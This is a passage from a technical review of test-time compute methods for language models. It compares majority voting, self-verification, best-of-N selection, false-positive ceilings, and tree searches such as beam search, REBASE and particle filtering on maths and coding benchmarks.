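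One remedy is to vote only on the questions where voting helps. Bahuguna used the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question, which raised accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are somewhat too high because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number and to measure accuracy. Corrected for this, the possible gain over a single attempt is probably 10 to 12 percentage points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

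Without the answer key, the level of agreement among samples was little help in finding the questions that voting harms. Even on the questions with the most agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Bahuguna tested a rule that accepts the most common of eight answers if at least three-quarters agree, and otherwise votes among 64. The rule matched the accuracy of always using 64 to within 0.2 points with about a third fewer samples, but it doesn't identify the questions that voting harms.

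The possible gain is also large for even smaller models. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with about half a billion and one billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Choosing ideally when to take a five-way vote gave 9% to 74% more correct answers than always voting, with less than a third of the computation. This choice also relied on the answer key, so the result shows only what a perfect rule could achieve.

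### The ceiling in released sampling logs

Bay and Yearick measured the ceiling on data that other researchers released. Their main source was a log from Hugging Face in which a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, attempted each MATH-500 problem 256 times. They also used the GSM8K attempts from *Large Language Monkeys*.

| Model and benchmark | Attempts per problem | Single attempt | Vote | Coverage |
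|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |

On MATH-500, the vote reached 45% by about 64 attempts and hardly moved after that. Coverage was 43 points higher, so on about 215 of the 500 problems the model produced a right answer at least once but the vote returned a wrong one. The gap would probably widen with more attempts, since coverage can keep rising. Bay and Yearick could not measure voting on the larger MATH log because their program for extracting answers reads only plain numbers. Brown and colleagues had already found almost no gain from voting on that log beyond about 100 attempts.

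In the MATH-500 log, voting got 45% of the problems right, even though more than half of the model's attempts were correct on only 20% of them. On another 25% of the problems, most attempts were wrong, but the wrong answers were scattered, so the right answer was still the most common.

Bay and Yearick suggest that the number of samples worth drawing depends on how many different answers the model gives. They measure this by the effective number of answers, 1/Σp(a)², where p(a) is the probability of answer a. Its median on MATH-500 was about 13. The effective number seems a poor guide for individual problems, where the gap between the probabilities of the top two answers matters more. Problem A, for example, has about three effective answers, yet a vote among 100 samples still gets it wrong 19% of the time.

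### The effective number of samples

Bay and Yearick's estimate that even unlimited attempts at one problem are worth only about two independent observations concerns a different matter, the precision of a model's average score on a benchmark. Attempts at one problem resemble survey responses from members of one household, because they share the problem's difficulty. The estimate therefore uses a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent observations that n attempts are worth:

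n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ = Var(p) / (s(1 − s))

Here s is the average single-attempt success rate on the benchmark, and Var(p) is the variance of the single-attempt success rate across problems. If all problems are equally hard, ρ is 0 and every attempt counts fully. If the model always solves some problems and never solves the others, ρ is 1 and further attempts at the same problem add nothing. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ.

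For Llama-3-8B on MATH, ρ is 0.48, so the limit is 2.1, and ten attempts are already worth 1.9.

Voting may still help after two samples, because the correlation ρ comes from differences between problems. When the system votes on one problem, the difficulty is fixed and each sample is a fresh draw from the same distribution of answers. Bay and Yearick checked this with five runs of the MATH-500 experiment, and the success rate on a given problem barely varied between runs beyond ordinary sampling noise. The paper's abstract presents the effective number of samples as the general cutoff for sampling, without separating differences between problems from repeated sampling on one problem.

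### Tests on newer models

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tried voting with four models from late 2025 on 100 GSM8K problems:

| Model | 1 sample | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 74.3% |

Voting seems to have helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini, made no difference to DeepSeek and hurt Claude. But only GPT-5.2's gain with five samples was statistically significant. With eight comparisons, there is about a one-in-three chance of at least one significant result even if voting has no effect.

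The scores are also suspicious. Llama-3-8B, a far weaker model, gets 77% on GSM8K with a single attempt, so 78% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 is implausibly low. Mehta limited each solution to 1,024 tokens and, when a solution had no clearly marked answer, took the last number in the text. Either choice could cause correct work to be marked wrong. A score of 74.3% is impossible on 100 problems, so some of Claude's results are probably missing.

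Mehta reports that voting "broke" 23% of the easy problems, where "easy" means that the model got the problem right in one sample. A problem that the model solves in 30% of samples has a 30% chance of counting as easy, and a later vote may well get it wrong. The model wrote each solution without seeing the others, so the losses can't be explained by Mehta's suggestion that Claude overthinks and second-guesses correct answers when it has to produce several solutions.

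For agents that take many steps before answering, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that voting among three runs added only 0 to 2 points. The paper's explanation is that an early wrong action commits the agent to a bad path, so different runs end in the same wrong answer. But three runs is a very small vote. In the two-problem example above, voting among three would add less than half a point, even though the eventual gain is 15. Agreement was more useful for deciding whether to answer. For three of the four models, answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points but left roughly 40% of the questions unanswered.

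Repeated mistakes may also limit how much voting improves the accuracy of reasoning models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that a model's wrong answers match each other more often when it reasons at length first.

### Voting compared with tree search

Voting needs no scoring model, so it avoids the work of training one and the errors one would make. Voting works with any model whose answers a program can compare. rStar-Math's tree search, by contrast, depends heavily on its scoring model.

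Voting cannot recover a rare right answer, but a good scoring model could still pick it out. Tree search can also improve voting by making right answers more common among the candidates, as it did in the earlier rStar system. Wu and colleagues suspect the same effect explains why their search method, REBASE, levelled off at a higher accuracy than ordinary sampling on MATH.

Voting therefore works best on benchmarks with short final answers and many different ways to be wrong, such as GSM8K and much of MATH. Wrong answers on these benchmarks are scattered, so the right answer can win with well under half of the votes. Voting helps less on multiple-choice benchmarks such as GPQA, because there are only a few wrong options and one tempting option can collect most of the errors. It also has little room to improve accuracy on a nearly solved benchmark. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing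 Its Edge*, had a second model pick the most consistent of 15 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, which raised accuracy from 98% to 99.6% but used about 15 times as many tokens.

Plain voting hardly works on CodeContests, MiniF2F and SWE-bench Lite, because two correct programs or proofs are rarely identical, so there is no common answer to count. These benchmarks have tests or a proof checker, which can accept a correct answer even if it appears only once in 10,000 attempts.

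## Choosing answers with a verifier

How often a verifier recovers a right answer that voting misses depends mostly on how many wrong answers also pass the check.

### Gemini 1.5 Pro checks its own answers

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both to solve problems and to check the solutions, with no answer key, outside tool or specially trained scoring model. For each question, the procedure is:

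1. The model writes 200 solutions at a temperature of 1.5.
2. It checks each solution 50 times. In each check it rewrites the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looks for errors, and gives a verdict of right or wrong. The solution's score is the share of verdicts that say "right".
3. If the three highest-scoring solutions are within 5% of one another and disagree on the final answer, the model compares them in pairs, 100 times per pair. In each comparison it finds where the two solutions diverge and decides which is right at that point.
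4. The system returns the solution that wins the most pairings, or simply the highest-scoring one if step 3 wasn't needed.

Language models often overlook mistakes in a solution, but they do better when told where to look. Comparing two solutions can help because a disagreement between them shows where a mistake may be.

These are counts of correct answers. LiveBench is a benchmark designed to keep its questions out of training data. Its reasoning part consists of logic and spatial puzzles.

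| Method | AIME 2024 (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Vote among 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Vote among 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| Checks only | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| Checks and comparisons | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

On MATH, the checks alone did slightly worse than voting. The three best solutions to a question had an average score of nearly 90%, so the scores barely separated them, and the whole advantage over voting came from the comparisons. On LiveBench Reasoning, nearly all of the advantage came from the checks.

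Checking is expensive. One check of an AIME solution takes about 13,000 tokens, so the 10,000 checks for each question take about 130 million, which cost roughly $650 at the time. The 200 solutions take at most 1.6 million tokens. On the other benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues saved about 70% of the tokens by dropping solutions that did badly in their first ten checks. Using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker cut the cost to about $12 per question but also lost much of the benefit. With Flash checking Pro's solutions, the system solved 84 LiveBench Reasoning questions instead of 97, and 456 MATH questions, fewer than voting did. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) argues that at realistic budgets, a trained model that outputs only a score is more efficient than written checks.

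### More solutions and more checks

Zhao and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on the numbers of solutions and checks by drawing random subsets of both from the main run, leaving out the comparisons. Accuracy rose most when both numbers increased together. Scores were noisy when there were few checks, and a small set of solutions often contained no correct answer. Accuracy had not levelled off on any of the four benchmarks at 200 solutions and 50 checks.

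When the verifier checked each solution 50 times, accuracy on AIME and LiveBench Reasoning kept rising with the number of solutions, even after voting had stopped improving. On AIME, a vote among 10,000 solutions was no more accurate than a vote among 50, so spending the checking compute on generating more solutions to vote on would not have helped.

Zhao and colleagues found that a verifier's accuracy rose with the number of solutions it chose from, even though a larger pool also contains more wrong solutions that could mislead it. They measured this on questions for which at least one solution was right, leaving out those that voting already answered correctly. They call the effect implicit scaling and attribute it to larger pools being more likely to include a right solution that is also well written, since such solutions are easier to verify.

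### Why AIME gained most

The gain from a verifier depends on how many right answers voting misses, which is coverage minus voting accuracy, and how many of those the verifier recovers. The last column of the table below shows the share of that gap the verifier recovers.

| Task | Vote | Verifier | Coverage | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 53.3% | 73.3% | 57% |
| Zebra puzzles | 50.0% | 67.4% | 97.8% | 36% |
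| Competition maths | 66.2% | 83.1% | 93.0% | 63% |
| Web of Lies (logic) | 75.5% | 91.8% | 100% | 67% |
| Spatial reasoning | 33.3% | 46.7% | 95.6% | 21% |
| AMPS Hard (synthetic maths) | 70.6% | 77.7% | 91.8% | 33% |
| MATH | 92.0% | 93.4% | 99.0% | 20% |
| Olympiad | 25.0% | 22.7% | 45.5% | −11% |

AIME has a wide gap, and the verifier closes more than half of it. The gap is wider on spatial reasoning, but the verifier recovers little of it. On MATH, voting leaves only 7 points to gain. Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss on the Olympiad task to an unusual question format that doesn't suit their checking method. Coverage on Web of Lies also overstates the model's ability, because each answer consists of three yes-or-no verdicts, and 200 random guesses would almost certainly include the right combination.

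On one AIME problem, the verifier picked out a correct answer that voting would have missed. Gemini gave the correct answer, 601, in only one of 200 solutions, while 124 gave the answer 1. The verifier scored the correct solution at 98%, the best wrong answer at 76%, and the most common answer at 36%. A random 50 of those 200 solutions would include the correct one only a quarter of the time, which is why AIME benefits so much from more solutions.

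The AIME result comes from a single run on 15 questions, in which the verifier got four more right than voting did. The verifier's advantage is believable because LiveBench shows the same pattern on more questions. But the AIME run is too small to estimate the size of the gain reliably, or to give much support to the claim that accuracy on AIME follows a power law.

### The false-positive ceiling

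Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and also accepts wrong ones at a rate f, the false-positive rate. On each attempt, the chance of a right answer that passes is p, and the chance of a wrong answer that passes is (1 − p)f. If the system returns the first answer that passes, that answer is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. Further attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they do not make a passing answer more likely to be right. With f = 0.05, an accepted answer is right about 95% of the time when p = 0.5, but only 17% of the time when p = 0.01. Here is the ceiling for other combinations:

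| p | f = 0.05 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 9% | 50% |

A verifier is therefore useful on a hard problem only if f is well below p. An error rate that hardly matters on easy problems can mean that most of the accepted answers to hard problems are wrong.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the accuracy after N attempts, which is the ceiling multiplied by the chance that at least one answer has passed:

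accuracy = ceiling × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = p + (1 − p)f

For p = 0.01 and f = 0.05, accuracy is 1% with one attempt, 8% with ten and 17% with 100, where it levels off. Coverage keeps rising, from 63% at 100 attempts to over 99.9% at 1,000. If the verifier accepts right answers at a rate t below 1, tp replaces p in the ceiling formula's numerator and first denominator term, and likewise in s. Rejecting half of the right answers lowers the ceiling as much as doubling f would. If f is zero, rejecting right answers only increases the number of attempts needed.

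### Wrong programs that pass their tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. They used each benchmark's unit tests as the verifier, then checked which passing programs were correct by running HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which extend the same benchmarks with many more tests. They had 200 programs per HumanEval problem for most models and at least 50 per MBPP problem for every model.

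The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed the fuller tests. For several of the weaker models, a program that passed the original tests was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would let those models match GPT-4o with these tests. In a sample of ten wrong programs that had passed, common faults were logic errors, mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and code too slow for large inputs. One program was supposed to keep the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

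Also using the original tests for the final score would have hidden all of this, because every accepted program would have counted as correct.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked when a system should stop trying if a right program scores 1 and a wrong one carries a fixed penalty. In their simple model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of problems are easy, with an 87% chance that each attempt is right, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. A wrong program passes the verifier a quarter of the time. The formula then gives an accuracy ceiling of 96% on easy problems and 37% on hard ones. Of the problems whose first program is rejected, 83% are hard, so most programs accepted later are for hard problems, where a passing program is probably wrong. Another attempt at a hard problem lowers the score on average if the penalty is more than about 0.6.

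In the experiments, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models shown, even with free computation. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero. Attempts beyond the best number reduced the net value, but they did not lower the score when wrong programs carried no penalty. Stroebl and colleagues don't say what penalty applies in practice, and they tested only short coding problems with tests written by people.

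Iyengar's later measurements seem to contradict those of Stroebl and colleagues because the two papers use different denominators. Iyengar reports the false-positive rate as the share of wrong programs that pass, which is f in the formula above, while Stroebl and colleagues plot the share of passing programs that are right. On HumanEval+, Iyengar finds that f rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are subtler and pass more often, but it makes far fewer of them. A passing program is right 97% of the time when p = 0.9 and f = 0.31, compared with 88% when p = 0.1 and f = 0.015.

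### Can better use of the verifier raise the ceiling?

Stroebl and colleagues studied tests that a program either passes or fails. A graded score allows a stricter pass mark, which can lower f. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that the limit for a given question then depends on the strictest pass marks. If right answers clear those marks r times as often as wrong ones, accuracy approaches

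rp / (rp + 1 − p)

A ratio of r = 20 gives the same ceiling as f = 0.05. If some pass mark accepts a few right answers and no wrong ones, the ceiling is 100%.

This explains how Gemini could find an answer that appeared once in 200 attempts. Zhao and colleagues tested their checking method on 120 solutions to six earlier AIME problems. With the pass mark set to make its two error rates equal, the method passed 7% of wrong solutions and failed 7% of right ones. At those rates, returning any passing solution to a problem with p = 0.005 would give the right answer only about 6% of the time. However, among the 200 solutions to the AIME problem above, only the right one would have passed with a pass mark of 90%.

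Dorner and colleagues also proved that results with few attempts generally cannot predict accuracy with many. Accuracy depends on how well the verifier filters out the worst answers when there are few attempts, and on how well it ranks the best answers when there are many. Two verifiers can therefore give the same accuracy with few attempts but different accuracy with many, as the researchers observed on a GSM8K question.

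Repeated checking can also help, but only if the checks make different mistakes. Iyengar tested this with eight language models as judges of answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, replacing one judgement with a majority of nine raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, so final accuracy hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, the same change reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four solutions per question and 4.8 points with 64.

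A stricter verifier can also lower accuracy when there are few attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 software bugs, Iyengar found that using a model to filter a single attempt lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct fixes and there was no second attempt to use instead. Iyengar therefore recommends measuring the verifier's errors on a small labelled sample before choosing the number of attempts and the pass mark. On new problems, plans made this way came within 0.8 points of the best available choice.

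### Why best-of-N can decline

With a simple pass-or-fail verifier, accuracy on a problem levels off as the number of attempts grows. With best-of-N, accuracy can fall, because the method always returns the highest-scoring answer, and a larger sample is more likely to include a rare wrong answer that the scorer overrates.

Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and every right answer scores 0.8. Nearly all wrong answers score 0.4, but one attempt in a thousand produces a wrong answer that scores 0.95. Best-of-N succeeds if the N attempts include a right answer and none of the overrated ones, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.699^N:

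| Attempts (N) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 96% | 90% | 37% | under 0.1% |

The scorer ranks correct answers above wrong ones in nearly every comparison and works extremely well for small N, but its average accuracy is a poor guide to its performance at large N. The GSM8K verifier of Cobbe and colleagues may have had this problem, since its accuracy began to fall when it chose among more than about 400 solutions. A process reward model that guides tree search can have the same weakness.

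*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) tested four scorers on answers from Phi-3-Mini, with N = 8,192. On GSM8K, best-of-N with the weakest scorer lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while the two strongest scorers raised it by 12% and 13%. On MATH, all four scorers gave higher average accuracy than a single answer, though the weakest one's gain was within the margin of error. A large N therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, and with a better scorer the decline can start at a larger N than anyone tests.

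Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, draws an answer at random instead of taking the one with the highest score. It increases each answer's chance in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, up to an adjustable limit. If the limit were tenfold in the example above, the overrated answer would be returned at most 1% of the time, however large N became. In the Phi-3-Mini tests, the method produced a gain of 0.9%, within the margin of error, instead of the 5.6% loss. With the strongest scorers on GSM8K, it did about as well as best-of-N.

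### Best-of-Majority

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) combines voting with scoring. The method draws N solutions and groups them by final answer. It discards every answer whose share of the solutions is below a threshold α, then returns the remaining answer with the highest score. In the experiments, an answer's score is the average score of the solutions that reached it. For tasks that allow several submissions, the method can return the k best answers.

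Best-of-Majority is based on the idea that a scorer is least reliable on unusual answers, since it saw few like them in training. Best-of-N becomes more likely to pick such answers as N grows. Voting avoids them, but it fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one. In Best-of-Majority, the right answer only has to be common enough to pass a threshold, and the highest-scoring answer among those that pass is chosen.

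Di and colleagues prove a limit on the expected loss, meaning how far the method's chance of returning the right answer falls below 100%. For a problem with one right answer, which the model gives with probability p, the loss is at most

e + O(√(ε² / (pk)))

Here ε² bounds the scorer's average squared error over the model's own answers, e is its error on the right answer, and O hides a constant factor. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. With best-of-N, however, the worst-case loss grows with N until it reaches a constant.

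The guarantee holds only if the threshold is 3p/4 and N is at least (16/p) · ln(k/(pε²)), so applying it requires knowing roughly how often the model is right. The guarantee is also weak when correct answers are rare. If ε² = 0.001 and the system returns one answer, the explicit bound in the proof allows a loss of about 20 points when p = 0.1 with 3,000 samples, but more than 60 points when p = 0.01, even with 30,000. Both figures exclude e. These are worst-case bounds, so actual losses can be far smaller.

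Di and colleagues tested the method on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-4B, using 100 to 2,000 samples. As the number of samples grew, voting accuracy stayed flat and best-of-N accuracy tended to fall. Best-of-Majority beat both from 200 samples upwards, and its accuracy did not decline much. They set the threshold at 0.5% in most tests. Gemini's one right solution in 200 has a frequency of exactly 0.5%, so a slightly higher threshold would have discarded it. Best-of-Majority gives up some of the rare right answers that made checking so valuable in Zhao and colleagues' study, but it protects against overrated wrong answers.

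### Sound checkers, partial checkers and none

A proof checker such as Lean has a false-positive rate of f = 0, so false positives don't limit selection accuracy on MiniF2F, which rises as long as coverage does. If the checker times out on some valid proofs, the search only takes longer.

Partial checkers can accept wrong answers and reject valid ones. Unit tests pass some wrong programs, and checkers for maths benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid answers, as *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes. Accepting wrong answers may hardly matter at small budgets. Iyengar proves that it reduces accuracy by at most N times the average f, so with f = 0.001, 20 attempts lose at most 2 points. Accuracy therefore stays close to coverage at first and falls below it later, and how soon depends on how often the tests accept wrong programs. The public tests on CodeContests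 rarely do, whereas HumanEval's tests accept many of GPT-4o's wrong programs.

Many tasks, including graduate science questions and proofs written in ordinary language, have no mechanical checker. For these, a system has to rely on a model's judgement. A method of judging that works on one benchmark can fail on another. Iyengar tested a score that combines many judges and reward models. Choosing the highest-scoring answer gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, against about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, which was worse than using a single judgement.

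*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) checks written proofs with a system in which one part proposes errors and another takes 16 votes on whether each error is real. Extra compute can go into examining smaller and smaller pieces of the proof. More votes on the same proposed error make the estimated verdict more precise, but beyond a certain number they stop improving the result.

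## Search methods compared at equal compute

The value of scoring partial solutions as well as complete ones depends on how much compute it takes, and the number of rollouts is a poor measure of compute. In independent sampling, every token belongs to a candidate answer, but a tree search also generates steps that it then discards. A tree search designed by Wu and colleagues used 41% more arithmetic operations than independent sampling to get 32 solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, and 8% more on GSM8K. MCTS often generates dozens of times as many tokens as simpler methods, because many of its paths only help to estimate the value of a step.

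Scoring solutions also takes compute, but Wu and colleagues appear to have left it out, since they list the same compute for weighted voting, which needs a scorer, as for plain voting, which doesn't. The scorer had 34 billion parameters and needed about five times as much compute to read a token as a 7B model needs to write one. The omission matters little when two methods use the scorer equally, but it understates compute by a larger proportion for small models. By their count, 32 solutions from a 7B model take about a fifth as much compute as 32 from a 34B model. If the scorer read every token once, including it would raise that ratio to about three-fifths.

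### Beam search and best-of-N at five levels of difficulty

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) made the foundational comparison at equal compute in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Parameters*, first released in 2024. They drew 2,048 samples from Google's PaLM 2-S* on each of 500 MATH problems, then sorted the problems by single-attempt success rate into five levels of about 100 each. These levels predicted the benefit of extra compute better than MATH's own difficulty ratings.

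They compared three methods, all using the same process reward model:

- Best-of-N writes N full solutions, adds up the scores of those with the same final answer, and returns the answer with the highest total.
- Beam search writes N first steps, keeps the N/M with the highest scores, and writes M continuations of each. It repeats this until the solutions are complete, then chooses an answer in the same way as best-of-N.
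- Lookahead search is beam search with a more careful evaluation. Before scoring a step, the model writes up to k further steps, and the scorer judges the result. This costs N × (k + 1) samples, so with k = 3 a budget of 256 pays for only 64 beams.

Across all problems, beam search was more accurate than best-of-N at small compute budgets but less accurate at large ones. Lookahead search generally did worst, probably because its extra steps used so much of the budget. Snell and colleagues regard lookahead search as a fair stand-in for MCTS at test time because it is MCTS without the random exploration.

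The results varied with difficulty. On levels 1 and 2, the easiest, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On levels 3 and 4, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N. On level 5, no method made meaningful progress.

Beam search fell behind best-of-N on easy problems because it exploited the scorer's mistakes. Some of its solutions were full of repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. Best-of-N can also pick an overrated answer, but beam search selects for high scores at every step, so it has many more chances to be misled. Steering the model this way helps on harder problems, where it seldom finds the right approach on its own, but adds little on easy ones, where it usually does.

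The failure on level 5 may be partly due to the limited budget. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being right, 256 independent attempts will include a right answer only 23% of the time, and the scorer still has to select it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved nearly every MATH problem, but with 10,000 attempts per problem, checked against an answer key.

### Separate attempts or successive revisions

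Snell and colleagues also tested revision, in which the model reads its earlier answers and writes a new one. Asking a model to correct itself rarely works on reasoning problems, so they trained a model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. The model saw only wrong answers being revised in training, so it also turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones. The system therefore chose among all the answers in a sequence, by vote or by score, instead of returning the last.

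With this safeguard, N revisions in a row narrowly beat N separate attempts. Accuracy on easy problems was highest when the whole budget went into one sequence of revisions, and on harder problems when it was split among several sequences. Snell and colleagues suggest that revision improves an approach that is already roughly right, while separate attempts explore different approaches.

### What choosing a method per problem saves

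Since the best method depends on difficulty, Snell and colleagues used held-out problems to choose a method for each difficulty level and compute budget, then applied it to new problems of the same level. For search, this policy with 16 generations almost matched best-of-N with 64. For revision, it beat best-of-N with 256 samples while using only 64. The abstract reports an efficiency gain of more than fourfold, but the detailed results support a gain of up to fourfold for revision and nearly fourfold for search.

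The saving also excludes the compute used to estimate each problem's difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem, eight times the largest search budget. The difficulty levels also relied on an answer key, which a real system would not have, so the test was repeated with levels based on the scorer's average rating of the same samples. This worked about as well at small budgets, but some of the gain from choosing a search method disappeared at large ones. The fourfold figure therefore assumes that the difficulty is already known, and a practical system would need to estimate it with much less compute.

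Snell and colleagues then compared a smaller model using this policy with a model about 14 times larger that answered once, at equal total compute for training and use. On easy questions, when the models generated far fewer tokens in use than they were trained on, the smaller model was about 20% more accurate in relative terms. On hard questions with heavy use, it was 37% less accurate with revision and 53% less accurate with search. Heavy use favours the larger model because the compute saved on training the smaller one is spread over more questions.

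### REBASE: dividing the budget by score

Wu and colleagues designed their tree search, REBASE (short for reward balanced search), to be cheaper than MCTS. It decides how many continuations each partial solution gets from the scores alone, without playing any solution out to the end just to evaluate a step. Partial solution j gets

W_j = round( B · exp(R_j / T) / Σ_k exp(R_k / T) )

continuations, where R_j is its score, B is the number of solutions still to complete, and T sets how strongly the search favours high scores. Suppose B = 4 and four partial solutions score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. With T = 0.1, the value in the experiments, they get 3, 1, 0 and 0 continuations. With T = 1, each would get one. B falls by one whenever a solution is complete, and the search ends when it reaches zero, so a search that starts with a budget of 32 ends with about 32 answers to vote on.

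MCTS offers no such guarantee. In Wu and colleagues' tests on MATH, it did worse than independent sampling at every budget. It used 32 to 128 expansions, most of which added only two steps, so many branches never reached a final answer that could be counted in the vote. The paper also attributes the result to the compute used by rollouts, but its appendix describes a version in which the scorer rates new steps directly, without rollouts. The shortage of complete solutions therefore looks like the better explanation.

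REBASE did much better. These are its results on MATH-500, with votes weighted by score:

| Model | Method | Solutions | Trillion operations per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Independent samples | 256 | 870 | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | REBASE | 32 | 136 | 45.0% |
| Llemma-7B | Independent samples | 256 | 1,000 | 45.5% |
| Llemma-7B | REBASE | 32 | 148 | 46.8% |
| Llemma-34B | Independent samples | 64 | 1,210 | 46.7% |
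| Llemma-34B | REBASE | 32 | 708 | 49.2% |

REBASE's advantage again came from the harder problems. It did about as well as independent sampling on the two easiest of MATH's own five levels and clearly better on the other three. It also helped more on the harder benchmark. With 32 solutions from Mistral-7B, switching from independent sampling to REBASE added 5.3 points on MATH-500 but only 0.7 on GSM8K, where independent sampling already reached 89.1%. Unlike beam search, REBASE did not lose accuracy on the easy problems, but the comparison by level stopped at 64 samples, a quarter of Snell and colleagues' largest budget.

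### Particle filtering: giving weaker paths a chance

Beam search ignores error in the scores, so it permanently discards a partial solution that just misses the cut. The partial solutions it keeps can also become nearly identical. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) compared the text of different beams on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and found that most similarities exceeded 0.95. Branches also tended to become similar on GSM8K under both beam search and MCTS, even with a 32-billion-parameter model.

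*A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj et al., 2025) replaces the fixed cut with random sampling, using a method called particle filtering. The method starts with N partial solutions, or particles. After each step, it converts their scores into probabilities with softmax, then uses those probabilities to draw N particles with replacement. The draw usually copies high-scoring particles several times and drops low-scoring ones, but a low-scoring particle can survive. For example, when N = 64, a particle with a probability of 0.5% has a 27% chance of surviving the round. REBASE would give the same particle 0.32 continuations, which rounds to zero.

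Puri and colleagues compared the method with weighted best-of-N and with diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), which runs several small beam searches separately so that one branch can't take over. These are the MATH-500 scores with a budget of 64 generations and the same 7B scorer:

| Model | Single answer | Weighted best-of-N | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% | 47.8% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
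| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 59.0% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

With a budget of 8, particle filtering matched DVTS with a budget of 32 for the smaller Llama model and 128 for the larger one. The paper's claim of 4 to 16 times faster scaling is based on these results. Its lead over DVTS was much smaller with the Qwen models, which had less room to improve. On the 2024 AIME, particle filtering solved one or two more of the 30 problems than DVTS with each model, too few to mean much. The budget counts only generations, and Puri and colleagues acknowledge that running a reward model adds a lot of delay.

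### The best method also depends on the scorer and the model

Snell and colleagues trained a scorer on their own model's solutions. Most developers would instead use a ready-made scorer, which may have been trained on a different model's solutions. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested best-of-N, beam search and DVTS with seven such scorers and with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

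On MATH-500, search usually beat best-of-N with scorers from the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math families, but usually did worse with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow scorers. With the latter scorers, search with Llama-3.1-8B also did worse than a plain majority vote. An unreliable scorer does more damage in search than in best-of-N because search uses it to choose every step, so an early mistake can rule out the right answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends MCTS only with a scorer that is at least 90% accurate.

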